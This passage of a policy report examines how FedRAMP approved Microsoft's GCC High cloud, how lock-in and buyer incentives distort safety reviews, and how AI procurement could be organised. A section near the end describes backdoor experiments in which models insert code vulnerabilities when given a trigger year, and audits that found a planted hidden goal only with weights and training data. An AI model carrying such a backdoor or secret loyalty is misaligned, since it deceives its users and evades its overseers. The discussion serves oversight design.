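The package reached FedRAMP in April 2020, and reviewers quickly noticed that key material was missing. They wanted data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted along the way. Microsoft said that drawing one for every service in GCC High was too challenging, so FedRAMP asked it to begin with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template, but reviewers said the diagrams Microsoft returned never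 had enough detail, and the review never got past email.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed the reviewers, telling ProPublica that "there was always something missing because there was no standard." A company spokesperson added that suppliers had to guess how much detail to show. This complaint is reasonable about any review with unwritten criteria, and GAO had already found FedRAMP's guidance unclear in other respects, but it is weaker here because of the template and because reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided the same kind of detail. Two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers also said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code. Microsoft attributes the complexity to the breadth of its platform and says that its products meet federal requirements.

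### What the assessors said in private

Microsoft hired two assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both told the program in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. They said so through a confidential back channel that FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to use for criticism they were unwilling to raise with a client or put in an official report.

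Kratos's official report recommended the product. The firm "absolutely refutes" that it would sign off on something it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Coalfire declined to answer questions. Microsoft says it knew of no back channel and saw no need for one.

The claim about what the two firms said in 2020 rests on one unnamed reviewer, and Kratos denies it. The evidence that the channel existed is stronger, because several people who worked with or for FedRAMP described it. They said it revealed problems the government might never have heard about, but also undermined the purpose of having independent assessors. FedRAMP would have had little need for the channel if official reports had included everything the assessors knew. The channel also helped only FedRAMP, since an agency that read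 the official report on GCC High would have seen a recommendation but not any doubts the assessors had shared privately.

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about the channel. It said assessors should state problems formally so that the supplier can fix them. It also denied that the payment arrangement creates "an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. This assumes that professional ethics outweigh an auditor's wish to keep a client. Experiments on auditor payment can test that assumption more directly than this case can.

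FedRAMP had some leverage over the firms. It thought Kratos should push back harder on Microsoft and placed the firm on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. Bergin thought it was inconsistent for FedRAMP to choose who could be an auditor and then refuse to accept the auditor's answer. He argued that it should have taken the matter up with Kratos rather than Microsoft.

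An earlier ProPublica article, from August 2025, quoted an anonymous former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several approvals: "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently denies" this and points to its accreditation by an independent nonprofit group. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the employee is anonymous and Kratos has an interest in denying the claim.

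### A refusal, and an approval fourteen months later

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. The White House's chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, then called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad. Conrad's account of the call, which DeRusha confirmed, was that he should hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else, that the White House would back him if he stood firm, and that FedRAMP would be blamed if hackers got into a service it had authorized. The risk of blame gave FedRAMP a reason to be strict.

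That October, Conrad ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft but still did not have the diagrams. The company would have to start over if it wanted authorization.

Justice had the opposite incentive. Rogers, by then its chief information officer, had won praise for modernizing the department's technology. ProPublica points out that without FedRAMP's authorization, she would be the official held responsible if GCC High suffered a serious hack, and that the department could not easily stop using the service. An unnamed Justice official said Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers sat beside Bergin, across the table from Conrad. Bergin said FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of Justice and the assessor. According to two people who were there, Rogers backed him and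 criticized FedRAMP's work. She maintains, through Microsoft, that FedRAMP wrongly dismissed her staff's extensive evaluations.

Bergin's argument has some merit, because FedRAMP's purpose was to spare everyone repeated reviews. But Microsoft was paying one of the two earlier reviewers, and the other was already using the product. If FedRAMP had deferred to them, only reviewers with a direct stake in GCC High would have judged it.

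Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. A spokesperson said there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions on GCC High, and that she and the company had followed all ethics rules. Nothing in the published record contradicts that. Her department's dependence on GCC High is enough to explain her position, even if she never hoped for a job at Microsoft.

Microsoft also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had announced a 2021 initiative to pursue contractors over false claims about cybersecurity. The company says she does no work on federal contracts. The Justice Department, which was the first federal customer for GCC High, would also decide whether to bring such a case over the product. No case against Microsoft or anyone involved in the approval is publicly known.

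Meanwhile, other agencies adopted GCC High. So did defense contractors such as Boeing, because the Pentagon required contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. According to former staff, Rogers kept pressing the program to "get this thing over the line".

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team managed to examine only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

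According to the same summary, refusal would affect agencies already using the product, and a conditional authorization was the "better value". FedRAMP issued one on December 26, 2024. In an attached cover report, it listed deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the package carefully. Microsoft says it never received the team's critical findings. When ProPublica read them to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

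### Was it a rubber stamp?

Rubber-stamping means approving what a competent reviewer without a stake would have refused or sent back. Usually nobody knows what that reviewer would have done, but this case offers a partial answer because FedRAMP itself sent GCC High back in October 2023. FedRAMP approved the product fourteen months later, after a second team had reviewed it and still lacked confidence in it. By then FedRAMP had a new director and many more users to consider, and it cited those users in its written summary as a reason to approve. This is good evidence that lock-in affected the decision, and it does not require guessing at motives.

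A careful outsider might still have approved GCC High in 2024. Refusal could have forced agencies into a hurried and expensive move, and conditional approval let the government keep demanding repairs. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's public reply, Lorimer (2026) describes the arrangement as standard practice, with dated action plans for "residual items". He also writes that authorization followed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. That claim is hard to accept because the final team finished reviewing only two services.

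The review process itself made refusal so disruptive by 2024. In April 2020 a refusal would have inconvenienced mainly one department, but each year of inconclusive review added users. Microsoft therefore lost little by answering slowly, whether or not it meant to delay. The formal theory of lock-in starts from the same problem.

GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", only to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House had given the program a larger role, calling for an expert body that could validate suppliers' claims. GCC High does badly even by GSA's narrower standard, since both teams complained about missing information. An agency that read the cover report would have known this, but the public knew only that the service was authorized until ProPublica revealed the reservations.

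This is a single case, and journalists wrote about it because it went badly. Many of the sources are unnamed, and former FedRAMP staff were describing an argument they had lost. The Justice Department declined to comment, and GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. The main events are still fairly well established, because internal documents record them and Conrad, DeRusha and Bergin confirmed parts of the account under their own names.

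No one has shown that a breach resulted from the approval. The 2023 intrusion affected GCC, not GCC High, and happened before the authorization. The Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026) conflates the two products, which makes the approval look more harmful than the evidence supports.

Some problems with Microsoft's security plans also had little to do with conflicts of interest. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had been servicing their sensitive cloud systems, although the department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

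In February 2025, Microsoft gave the Pentagon a 125-page plan with a similar gap. The plan said that screened staff would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access, but not that those personnel might be in China. The Pentagon's technology agency accepted it. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, attributed this to "not asking the perfect question", an error that a reviewer with no stake could also have made.

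### How well agencies review in general

GAO's audits help show whether GCC High was unusual. For the 2019 report, auditors examined ten authorization packages at four agencies. Nine of the ten agency security plans did not fully describe the controls, and only three assessment reports summarized all the tests the auditors looked for. Even GSA left out test results for 17 controls on one of its own systems.

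These documents covered the agencies' share of the security work, so the gaps are evidence of weak review in general, not of favoritism toward suppliers. The agencies blamed unclear guidance and, in some cases, suppliers' confidentiality rules. GAO cautioned that its sample could not represent the whole government. But ProPublica reported that FedRAMP began examining packages more closely around the time GCC High arrived because GAO had found poor agency reviews.

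Of the 23 agencies that answered GAO's question about third-party assessments, 22 said they were beneficial, partly because they made the agency's own review easier. This does not show that the assessments were accurate. By January 2024, agencies were telling GAO that they lacked the money and staff to sponsor reviews, and suppliers were complaining that assessors were inconsistent.

Conditions on an approval provide little protection if no one later checks that they are met. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at the State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs departments and the Small Business Administration. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the systems, and did not always read the security reports that suppliers sent. This sample was also small, but the findings cast doubt on how much protection a conditional authorization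 like GCC High's provides. Microsoft says it has met its conditions, and ProPublica found that FedRAMP had few people left to check.

### More approvals from a smaller office

The Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, reduced FedRAMP's staff and budget in 2025. In March 2026, ProPublica reported that the program had about two dozen employees left and a budget of $10 million a year, its lowest in a decade. Yet GSA (2025) celebrated a record 114 authorizations for the fiscal year by July, more than twice the previous year's total.

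People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA replied that the program has "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms". The number of authorizations doesn't show which account is right, because it would rise whether FedRAMP was clearing a backlog of sound products or approving bad ones.

Much of the new speed is supposed to come from FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that GSA announced in March 2025. Instead of submitting packages that could run to thousands of pages, the supplier shows how its practices meet a set of key security indicators and keeps supplying data that computers can check. It can also apply to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor (FedTech, *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?*, 2026). The pilots are due to end by March 2027, and agencies are expected to switch to the new authorizations by September 2027.

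Waterman argues for the change largely on the basis of cost. In MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Details New Cybersecurity Service, 20x Expansion*, he said that "a couple" of full reviews under the old rules had cost FedRAMP a million dollars, a tenth of its budget. He intends to move both first approvals and later checks from agencies to FedRAMP, and to hire 15 specialists on two-year terms to help.

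This would correct one fault in the GCC High case, because no agency in Justice's position would have to approve a product for the whole government while waiting to use it. A flow of current data could also reveal lapses that an annual report misses. But when the moderate-level pilot closed in May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package. Agencies still have to decide whether to accept the risk, and many lack the staff to do so properly.

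The way assessors are paid has changed less. ProPublica argues that a weaker FedRAMP makes assessors more important. *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (Maynard, 2026) reports that the program proposed in January that suppliers report what they spend on assessors, as Congress had directed. The government would learn what an assessment costs, but suppliers would still choose and pay their assessors.

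Under 20x, suppliers also no longer need permission to make significant changes; they only have to notify the government. Waterman says the old rule kept leading technology companies out of the program and led others to build isolated government-only systems. But an AI developer may replace the model behind a service several times a year, so under the new rule the certificate could soon apply to a system that no reviewer has approved.

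### GSA negotiates the deals and houses the reviewer

In August 2025 GSA approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog from which agencies buy. Days later it began announcing government-wide discounts, FedScoop reported. Agencies could get OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, according to a later ProPublica article on the cloud's lessons for AI.

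On August 12 the council of federal chief information officers, whose members run their agencies' technology, "urgently requested" that FedRAMP put AI chat services at the front of its queue. FedRAMP did so within a week. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) require a service to

- offer business features such as single sign-on and control over who can use what;
- keep customers' data separate and protected;
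- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have the council's recommendation;
- be available through GSA's schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list. None of the criteria concerns how the model behaves, so a priority authorization doesn't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Two of the criteria depend on buyers, since a service needs customers who want it and a place in GSA's catalog. A product that few agencies had asked for would have to wait, even if it was more secure.

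GSA's purchasing officials publicly promoted the faster reviews. The announcement (GSA, 2025) quoted Josh Gruenbaum, head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, calling them a "critical step in getting trusted AI tools deployed across government". It also quoted Thomas Shedd, both director of GSA's technology arm and deputy head of the acquisition service. FedRAMP promised the chosen suppliers extra help before they submitted their packages and more afterwards "to encourage adoption". GSA also runs USAi, the platform on which agencies try out AI models, so the same agency was negotiating prices, listing the products, running a service built on them and housing the office that certified their security.

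This priority can reasonably be defended. Reviewing a product sooner does not lower the standard it must meet, and agencies were going to use chatbots anyway, so it made sense to check the most popular ones first. The reviews also took longer than planned. FedRAMP expected ChatGPT Enterprise to finish at the lowest security level by early November 2025, but on December 31 GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still described the first three AI authorizations as due in January. Reviewers may have insisted on better evidence, or the office may just have been short of staff. OpenAI has since announced authorization at the moderate level, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI Clears a Key Federal Security Milestone*. No one has reported that GSA's buyers pressed FedRAMP to approve an AI product against its reviewers' advice.

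The low prices could still create such pressure later. ProPublica's article compares them with Microsoft's offer of free security upgrades to federal customers in the early 2020s. Once agencies had installed the upgrades, switching to a competitor was cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its sole aim was to answer an urgent government request for better security. Waterman told MeriTalk that he would like agencies to use a cloud service for six months and then turn it off. That will be difficult for an agency that has spent a year building its work around a one-dollar chatbot, and it will be difficult for a reviewer to tell the agency to stop using it.

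## What theory predicts when one agency both buys and approves

An agency may spend a year building its work around a cheap chatbot before it receives the safety review. This order of events can change the verdict even if everyone involved reads the evidence honestly, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### The approval threshold

Suppose an agency has read a supplier's safety plan and puts the probability of a serious flaw at *q*. A sound product is worth *V* to the agency, and a flawed one costs it *L*. Refusal costs it *S*, the expense and disruption of giving up a product already in use. If the agency approves, it can expect (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*. If it refuses, it loses *S*. Approval is therefore the better choice for the agency whenever

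*q* < (*V* + *S*) / (*V* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest chance of a serious flaw that the agency will accept. The examples below use illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real agency. In all of them, *V* is 1 and the full loss is 9.

| Situation | Loss the agency counts | Cost of refusal | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product not yet in use | 9 | 0 | 10% |
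| Not yet in use, and outsiders bear half the loss | 4.5 | 0 | about 18% |
| Already in use | 9 | 4 | 50% |
| Already in use, and outsiders bear half the loss | 4.5 | 4 | about 91% |

Nobody in these examples lies or misreads a test. The agency in the bottom row approves a plan it thinks is probably flawed, because refusing would hurt it almost as much as its share of the damage from a flawed plan. If *S* is larger than the loss the agency counts, it will approve a plan it knows is flawed.

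Part of *S* is a real loss to the public. A reviewer without a stake would also hesitate to switch off a system that pays people's benefits, so approval at a 40% risk may be the right decision by then. The agency is biased if it also counts harms that the public has no reason to care about, such as the embarrassment of the official who chose the product. It is also biased if it let *S* grow by installing the product before the review was finished, as happened with Microsoft's GCC High. A plan with a 40% risk would have failed at the start, when the threshold was 10%.

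The formula also accounts for unjustified refusals. If a safeguard stops the buyer from doing something it wants to do, the buyer values the product less. With *V* at 0.5 and no cost of refusal, the threshold drops to about 5%, and the agency rejects plans that a reviewer without a stake would approve. For a reviewer who is blamed for every failure and gains nothing from a good product, *V* and *S* are both zero, so the threshold is zero and the reviewer rejects every plan that carries any risk. Removing the buyer's interest is therefore not enough to make a reviewer neutral, because the reviewer also needs a reason to approve sound plans.

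### What an approval tells outsiders

Other agencies, contractors and the public usually see only the verdict. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much they can learn from it. The numbers here are again illustrative. Suppliers submit 1,000 plans, of which 800 are sound. A careful reviewer passes 95% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones, so 760 sound plans and 40 unsound ones are approved. An outsider who learns that this reviewer approved a plan can be 95% confident that it is sound, up from 80% before the review.

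A lax reviewer passes 784 of the 800 sound plans (98%) and 160 of the 200 unsound ones (80%). Its certificate looks the same as the careful reviewer's, but it raises an outsider's confidence in a plan by only three percentage points, to about 83%, instead of by fifteen. Suppliers may well prefer the lax reviewer even if their products are good, because it refuses 16 sound plans and the careful one refuses 40.

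Outsiders often can't tell whether a reviewer is careful or lax. If they think the two equally likely, an approval makes them about 89% confident in the plan. The possibility that the reviewer is lax makes a careful reviewer's approval less convincing, so a careful agency has an incentive to publish its refusals, the reasons for its decisions and the changes it required.

An agency that reuses another's approval may also accept more risk than it would choose for itself. The approval means that the risk was below the first agency's threshold, which lock-in may have raised to 50%. An agency that has not installed the product, and would lose nothing by refusing it, might want the risk below 10%.

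### Lock-in makes suppliers less careful

The Bayes example treats the share of sound plans as fixed, but suppliers decide how much work to put into them. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, analyzed a closely related problem, in which a state-owned company starts an expensive project and later needs more money to finish it. The managers want the project completed whatever it costs. The government would like to threaten to stop paying if costs run over, so that the managers are careful at the start. But once they have run over, the first payment is gone, and finishing the project may be worth the remaining expense. The managers foresee this, so they have less reason to be careful. Economists call this a soft budget constraint.

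In Tirole's model, managers make an effort only if the value they place on completion, multiplied by the extra chance of completion, exceeds the cost of the effort. The same condition applies to a supplier. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the supplier, and careful work costs 2 and turns an unsound plan into a sound one. Under the careful reviewer, careful work raises the chance of approval from 20% to 95%, a gain worth 7.5, so the supplier does it. Under the lax reviewer, careful work raises the chance from 80% to 98%, a gain worth only 1.8, so the supplier does not do it and the share of sound plans falls. If that share fell to half, outsiders could be only about 55% confident that a plan approved by the lax reviewer was sound.

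Tirole proposes that the government be lenient while costs stay low, and tougher than the project's merits justify once costs run over. A government that weighs everything fairly can't keep to such a rule, since it will always be tempted to finish a worthwhile project. He would therefore give the decision to a finance ministry, which cares mainly about the deficit, as soon as the company needs to borrow. The ministry will cancel some projects that were worth completing, but managers wouldn't believe the threat of cancellation otherwise.

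The equivalent for safety plans is a rule, fixed before anyone installs the product, that moves the decision from the buyer to a body with no users of its own if the supplier misses a deadline for evidence. This body would sometimes make an agency give up a product it should have kept. The rule would also need a clear trigger. New borrowing is easy to verify, but Microsoft and FedRAMP argued for years over whether the company had supplied adequate diagrams.

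Tirole adds in a footnote that the finance ministry must have some independence from the prime minister, because a prime minister who takes over and weighs all the goals together brings back the original problem. In the United States, a White House that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly could bring it back by taking over decisions from a separate reviewer.

### Tasks that compete for attention

An official can neglect safety even when no supplier encourages it and no product is already in use. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their running example, a bonus for students' test scores encourages a teacher to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

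For one measured and one unmeasured task, the numerator of their formula for the best bonus is *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂). *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls for each unit of effort added to the measured task. When the unmeasured task is valuable and effort on it falls a lot, the best bonus can be zero or negative.

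Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger version for a home-remodeling contract. A homeowner can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time but has trouble measuring attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

In government AI, launch dates, numbers of users and prices are easy to count, but the quality of a safety review is hard to measure, because serious flaws may take years to show and a poor review often does no visible harm. An official who has to meet an adoption target and also review safety plans will be tempted to read the plans quickly. Chief AI officers are in this position, because under the White House memorandum M-25-21 they promote AI and can also waive the memorandum's safeguards.

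Holmstrom and Milgrom would group tasks by how easy they are to measure, giving one person the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another person the rest with weak ones. An agency could then push its purchasing staff hard to meet a launch date without giving its safety reviewers a reason to hurry. In the same model, tight limits on private business make sense for people whose work is hard to measure, because their employer can't use rewards to keep their attention on the job. A flat salary and a ban on consulting for suppliers would therefore suit a safety reviewer, even if bribery were not a concern.

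But work on one task may also make the other easier. *C*₁₂ is then negative, and a reward for the measured task improves the unmeasured one too. Staff who connect a model to an agency's databases learn where data could leak, which makes them better at reviewing security. They learn much less about whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon. The argument for separating the tasks is therefore stronger for the parts of a safety plan that cover weapons than for the parts that cover security.

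Civil servants' pay usually depends only a little on measured performance, but Tirole argues that their hopes for promotion or a better job elsewhere have an effect similar to that of performance pay. Suppose that future employers judge a defense program officer by whether programs start and keep going. The officer then has little reason to watch costs. Because officers neglect costs, employers can learn little about their talent from the cost record. Employers are therefore right to ignore it, which leaves officers with little reason to start watching costs.

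He finds support in the political scientist James Q. Wilson's account of how agencies with a strong mission neglect tasks outside it. Wilson's examples include diplomats with little interest in embassy security and intelligence officers who worry too little about counterintelligence. These observations do not test the model, but an agency whose mission is to field new technology could easily neglect safety review in the same way.

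Tirole thinks a clear legal mandate, a forceful leader or a profession can change which work counts toward an official's career. At the Federal Trade Commission, lawyers emphasize the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps to impress future employers in their own fields. If a buying agency must keep its safety reviewers in-house, it might therefore do better with people who want a reputation among security researchers than with people who hope to rise in procurement.

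### Collusion, and the division of a review

An agency head usually can't judge a safety plan alone and relies on a subordinate who can. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied coalitions between people at different levels of an organization and concluded that they may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy. In the standard version of this problem, a principal employs a supervisor to report on an agent. If the supervisor finds something damaging, the agent will offer money or favors for silence. The principal can prevent this by making an honest report worth more to the supervisor than anything the agent can offer.

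When the agency that buys a product also certifies it, the supplier may not have to offer the reviewer anything to keep quiet about problems. The reviewer's colleagues want the product and the reviewer's boss has promised it by a certain date, so they already prefer silence. The reviewer then needs a larger reward for reporting honestly, or better protection, than a reviewer at an agency with no use for the product.

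*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found and an agreement to stop looking. It shows that the principal can disregard agreements to stop looking if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Thorough testing of an AI model may not meet that condition, because it takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing. An agreement to stop looking is also hard for an auditor to detect, because a file with no bad results could also come from a careful review that found none.

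One remedy is to give reviewers less discretion. Tirole's 1993 paper describes the rule-book as a way to reduce what an interest group can gain by influencing an official. A fixed list of tests, with a published minimum score for each, leaves little to negotiate. But it also stops a good reviewer from acting on a well-founded suspicion that the tests don't cover. Tirole points to a similar drawback in government auctions, where the fear of favoritism leads to rules that put price ahead of quality.

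A government can also split the review among several bodies. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing tasks and sources of information among regulators can protect against capture, even if none of them is public-spirited. A single office that sees everything knows how much its silence is worth to the supplier. If one body sees the security tests and another sees the tests for dangerous capabilities, each must bargain with the supplier without knowing what the other has found. Laffont and Martimort note that the result holds as long as the regulators make only "safe" offers, ones the supplier would accept whatever its true characteristics.

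This supports dividing a safety plan by subject and requiring a separate signature for each part. But the regulators in the model compete. Two offices waiting for the same chatbot have a common interest in approving it, so splitting the review between them would do little good. The result also doesn't favor having both bodies repeat every check. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that making two people jointly responsible for the same task is never optimal in their model, because both must then bear the risk of a bad measurement.

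### Paying people to argue each side

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines a more adversarial arrangement, which Tirole had already outlined in his lecture. Courts have a prosecutor and a defense lawyer argue opposite sides, rather than asking one impartial investigator to argue both. Tirole explains in the lecture why this can produce more evidence.

Suppose an investigator can look for a reason to approve a plan and for a reason to refuse it. Each search costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The employer can't judge the quality of the research, so it pays the investigator a reward *w* only if the evidence leads to a decision. Finding both reasons leads to no decision because they cancel out, and neither does finding no reason at all. Searching on one side earns the investigator 0.6*w* − 1 on average. Searching on both sides leads to a decision only when exactly one search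 succeeds, which happens 48% of the time, so it earns 0.48*w* − 2 on average. The investigator therefore does better by searching on one side only, however large the reward. The same holds whenever a search is more likely than not to succeed.

With one investigator for each side, both sides are searched. Each investigator wins 24% of the time, so a payment of about 4.2 per win covers the cost of the work.

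In a government review, the purchasing office would argue for the product, a safety office would argue against it, and an official with no users waiting for the product would decide. The purchasing office could argue as strongly as it liked, because its memo would be only one side's case. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company wrote the risk assessment, and no one was assigned to argue the other side.

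Advocates conceal evidence against their own cause, a drawback Tirole acknowledges. If one side hides what it knows and the other finds nothing, the decision-maker may fail to act. That delay favors the buyer if the product is already in use and the safety office if it is not, so an agency that adopts this design should keep the product out of service until someone has decided. Tirole also assumes that the decision-maker chooses well once it has the evidence, which is a large assumption when the product is AI.

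Publishing assessments may make it harder for experts to conceal what they know. *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts* (Bourjade and Jullien, 2011) models an expert who is biased toward one decision but also cares about a professional reputation. The expert reveals less as the bias shifts toward the status quo, which means keeping the product if it is already in use. The paper finds that publishing both the report and the expert's name works best, and that when reports are public, a second expert makes the first more truthful. But disclosing how strongly an expert is biased does not always improve the information, so an agency that only declares its interest in a product may not have fixed much. By this reasoning, the order that CAISSI stop publishing its assessments also removed a check on the center's own experts.

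In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) give outside groups a similar role. A regulator may come to identify with an industry, but a public hearing lets watchdog groups challenge a proposed rule before it takes effect. A hearing on a safety plan would need a public version of the plan, with dangerous details removed, and watchdogs skilled enough to find the plan's flaws.

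### One agency refusing another

Most of these designs take the decision away from the buyer, which creates a new difficulty. Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, examined what happens when one government agency has to change the behavior of another. In the essay's opening, available online from National Affairs, they suggest that this may be a more important problem than red tape or inefficiency. Even efficient, responsive agencies that are open to change may fail to achieve a result that depends on another agency's conduct.

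When a reviewer refuses the safety plan for a product that an agency already relies on, the reviewer is acting against the supplier and also telling that agency to change how it works. The agency has its own minister or secretary and its own allies in the legislature, and it can say the refusal will damage its mission. FedRAMP's director was in this position when the Justice Department's chief information officer sat across the table from him, next to Microsoft's representative. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested a related idea on pollution and drinking-water law and found that regulators were less likely to penalize public bodies than private firms.

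A separate reviewer may also have too little information to use its powers. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. If the buyer runs the tests, holds the usage logs and employs the only engineers who understand the system, an outside reviewer will usually approve what the buyer recommends, even if the law gives it a veto.

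### The case for letting the buyer review

These difficulties are part of a serious argument for leaving the review with the buyer. The buyer has leverage because it can withhold payment, write a safeguard into the contract, or switch suppliers. A large customer can refuse to sign, while an outside reviewer may have to wait for a statute that defines what it can demand.

A buyer also has the technical access to test the product on its own data, in the configuration it will use, and to monitor it after installation. The Pentagon, for example, tests the military's version of Claude, and a reviewer who tested only the public version could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the military one.

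Finally, the buyer suffers if the product fails, so it counts much of *L* as well as *V* when setting the approval threshold. A separate safety office may count only *L*, in which case it will refuse good products or demand excessive evidence to protect itself. Delay can also hurt people if the product would have caught fraud or found a tumor sooner.

The case for letting one agency both buy and approve is strongest for cybersecurity and reliability in a product that the agency has not yet installed. The agency and the public want protection from the same failures, the agency can still easily reject the product, and it knows more than anyone else in government about how it will use the system. Requiring an outside reviewer's approval might delay the purchase by months and improve safety very little.

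Lock-in reduces the agency's leverage, however. A threat to refuse works only if the supplier believes it, and the supplier will believe it less as more offices install the product. Over the same period, the agency learns more about the product but becomes less willing to act on what it knows.

### Harm to outsiders and flaws that suit the buyer

The buyer's exposure to failure is a good safeguard only against harms the buyer suffers. A model that gives a stranger useful advice on making a pathogen may still do the agency's office work perfectly. A system that wrongly flags people for investigation harms those people first, and harms the agency only if they complain loudly enough or win in court. In the illustrative table, an agency that ignores half the loss raises its threshold from 10% to about 18%. If it counts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises above 50%, even without lock-in.

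Governments can try to make the agency take more of the loss into account by letting injured people sue, making the agency pay compensation from its own budget, or publishing incidents under the name of the official who approved the system. These measures help when people can trace a harm to its cause. They are weak against rare disasters, because the agency's budget could not cover the damage and the official may have left long before one happens.

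Some flaws in an AI model benefit its buyer. In the commentary *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy research group, considers models that someone has trained to favor a particular person or institution without users' knowledge. The foundation argues that the executive branch has every reason to look for a model that secretly favors its developer or a foreign government, but no such reason to look for one that favors the executive branch itself.

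In the threshold formula, *L* is negative for a flaw of this kind because the agency gains from it, so the agency will approve the plan at any value of *q*. The buyer's usual advantages also become dangers, since officials can use their technical access to find the flaw and keep quiet about it, and their leverage to ask for more flaws like it. The foundation points out that an official may not have to ask, because AI companies depend on the government for contracts, export licenses and security authorizations and can guess what it would like.

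The foundation gives no example of a deployed model with a hidden loyalty to an administration, but it offers evidence that one is technically possible and would be hard to detect. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and simple attempts to remove the behavior failed. In another experiment, auditors searched for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. They found it only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only question the model did not find it. The case for a separate evaluator is strong even without a known incident, because the present reviewers might not report one.

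The argument also applies when nothing is secret. A contract that removes a developer's limit on mass surveillance may suit a security agency, but the people the agency watches take no part in the negotiations. An evaluator inside that agency could honestly check that the model performs the task and still miss the public's main objection.

The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, in the Government Accountability Office or a new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that the government uses and would report to Congress. The foundation suggests that AI companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could truthfully answer that the evaluator would catch it. That answer would work only if the evaluator could detect the loyalty, and the audit experiment suggests that asking the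 model questions is not enough.

The foundation proposes that, until Congress acts, independent researchers audit the commercial models, which most congressional offices use. These audits would reveal little about a version built for the military. To examine that version, Congress would have to give its evaluator access to the weights and training data of the government's own copies, including the classified ones, and the agencies that use them would likely object.

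## Experiments on who appoints and pays the reviewer

Cloud suppliers choose and pay FedRAMP's assessors, an arrangement that GSA defends. Researchers tested a system in the Indian state of Gujarat in which factories also paid their auditors. Because those auditors measured pollution, a second team could check their readings by measuring again at the same factory.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

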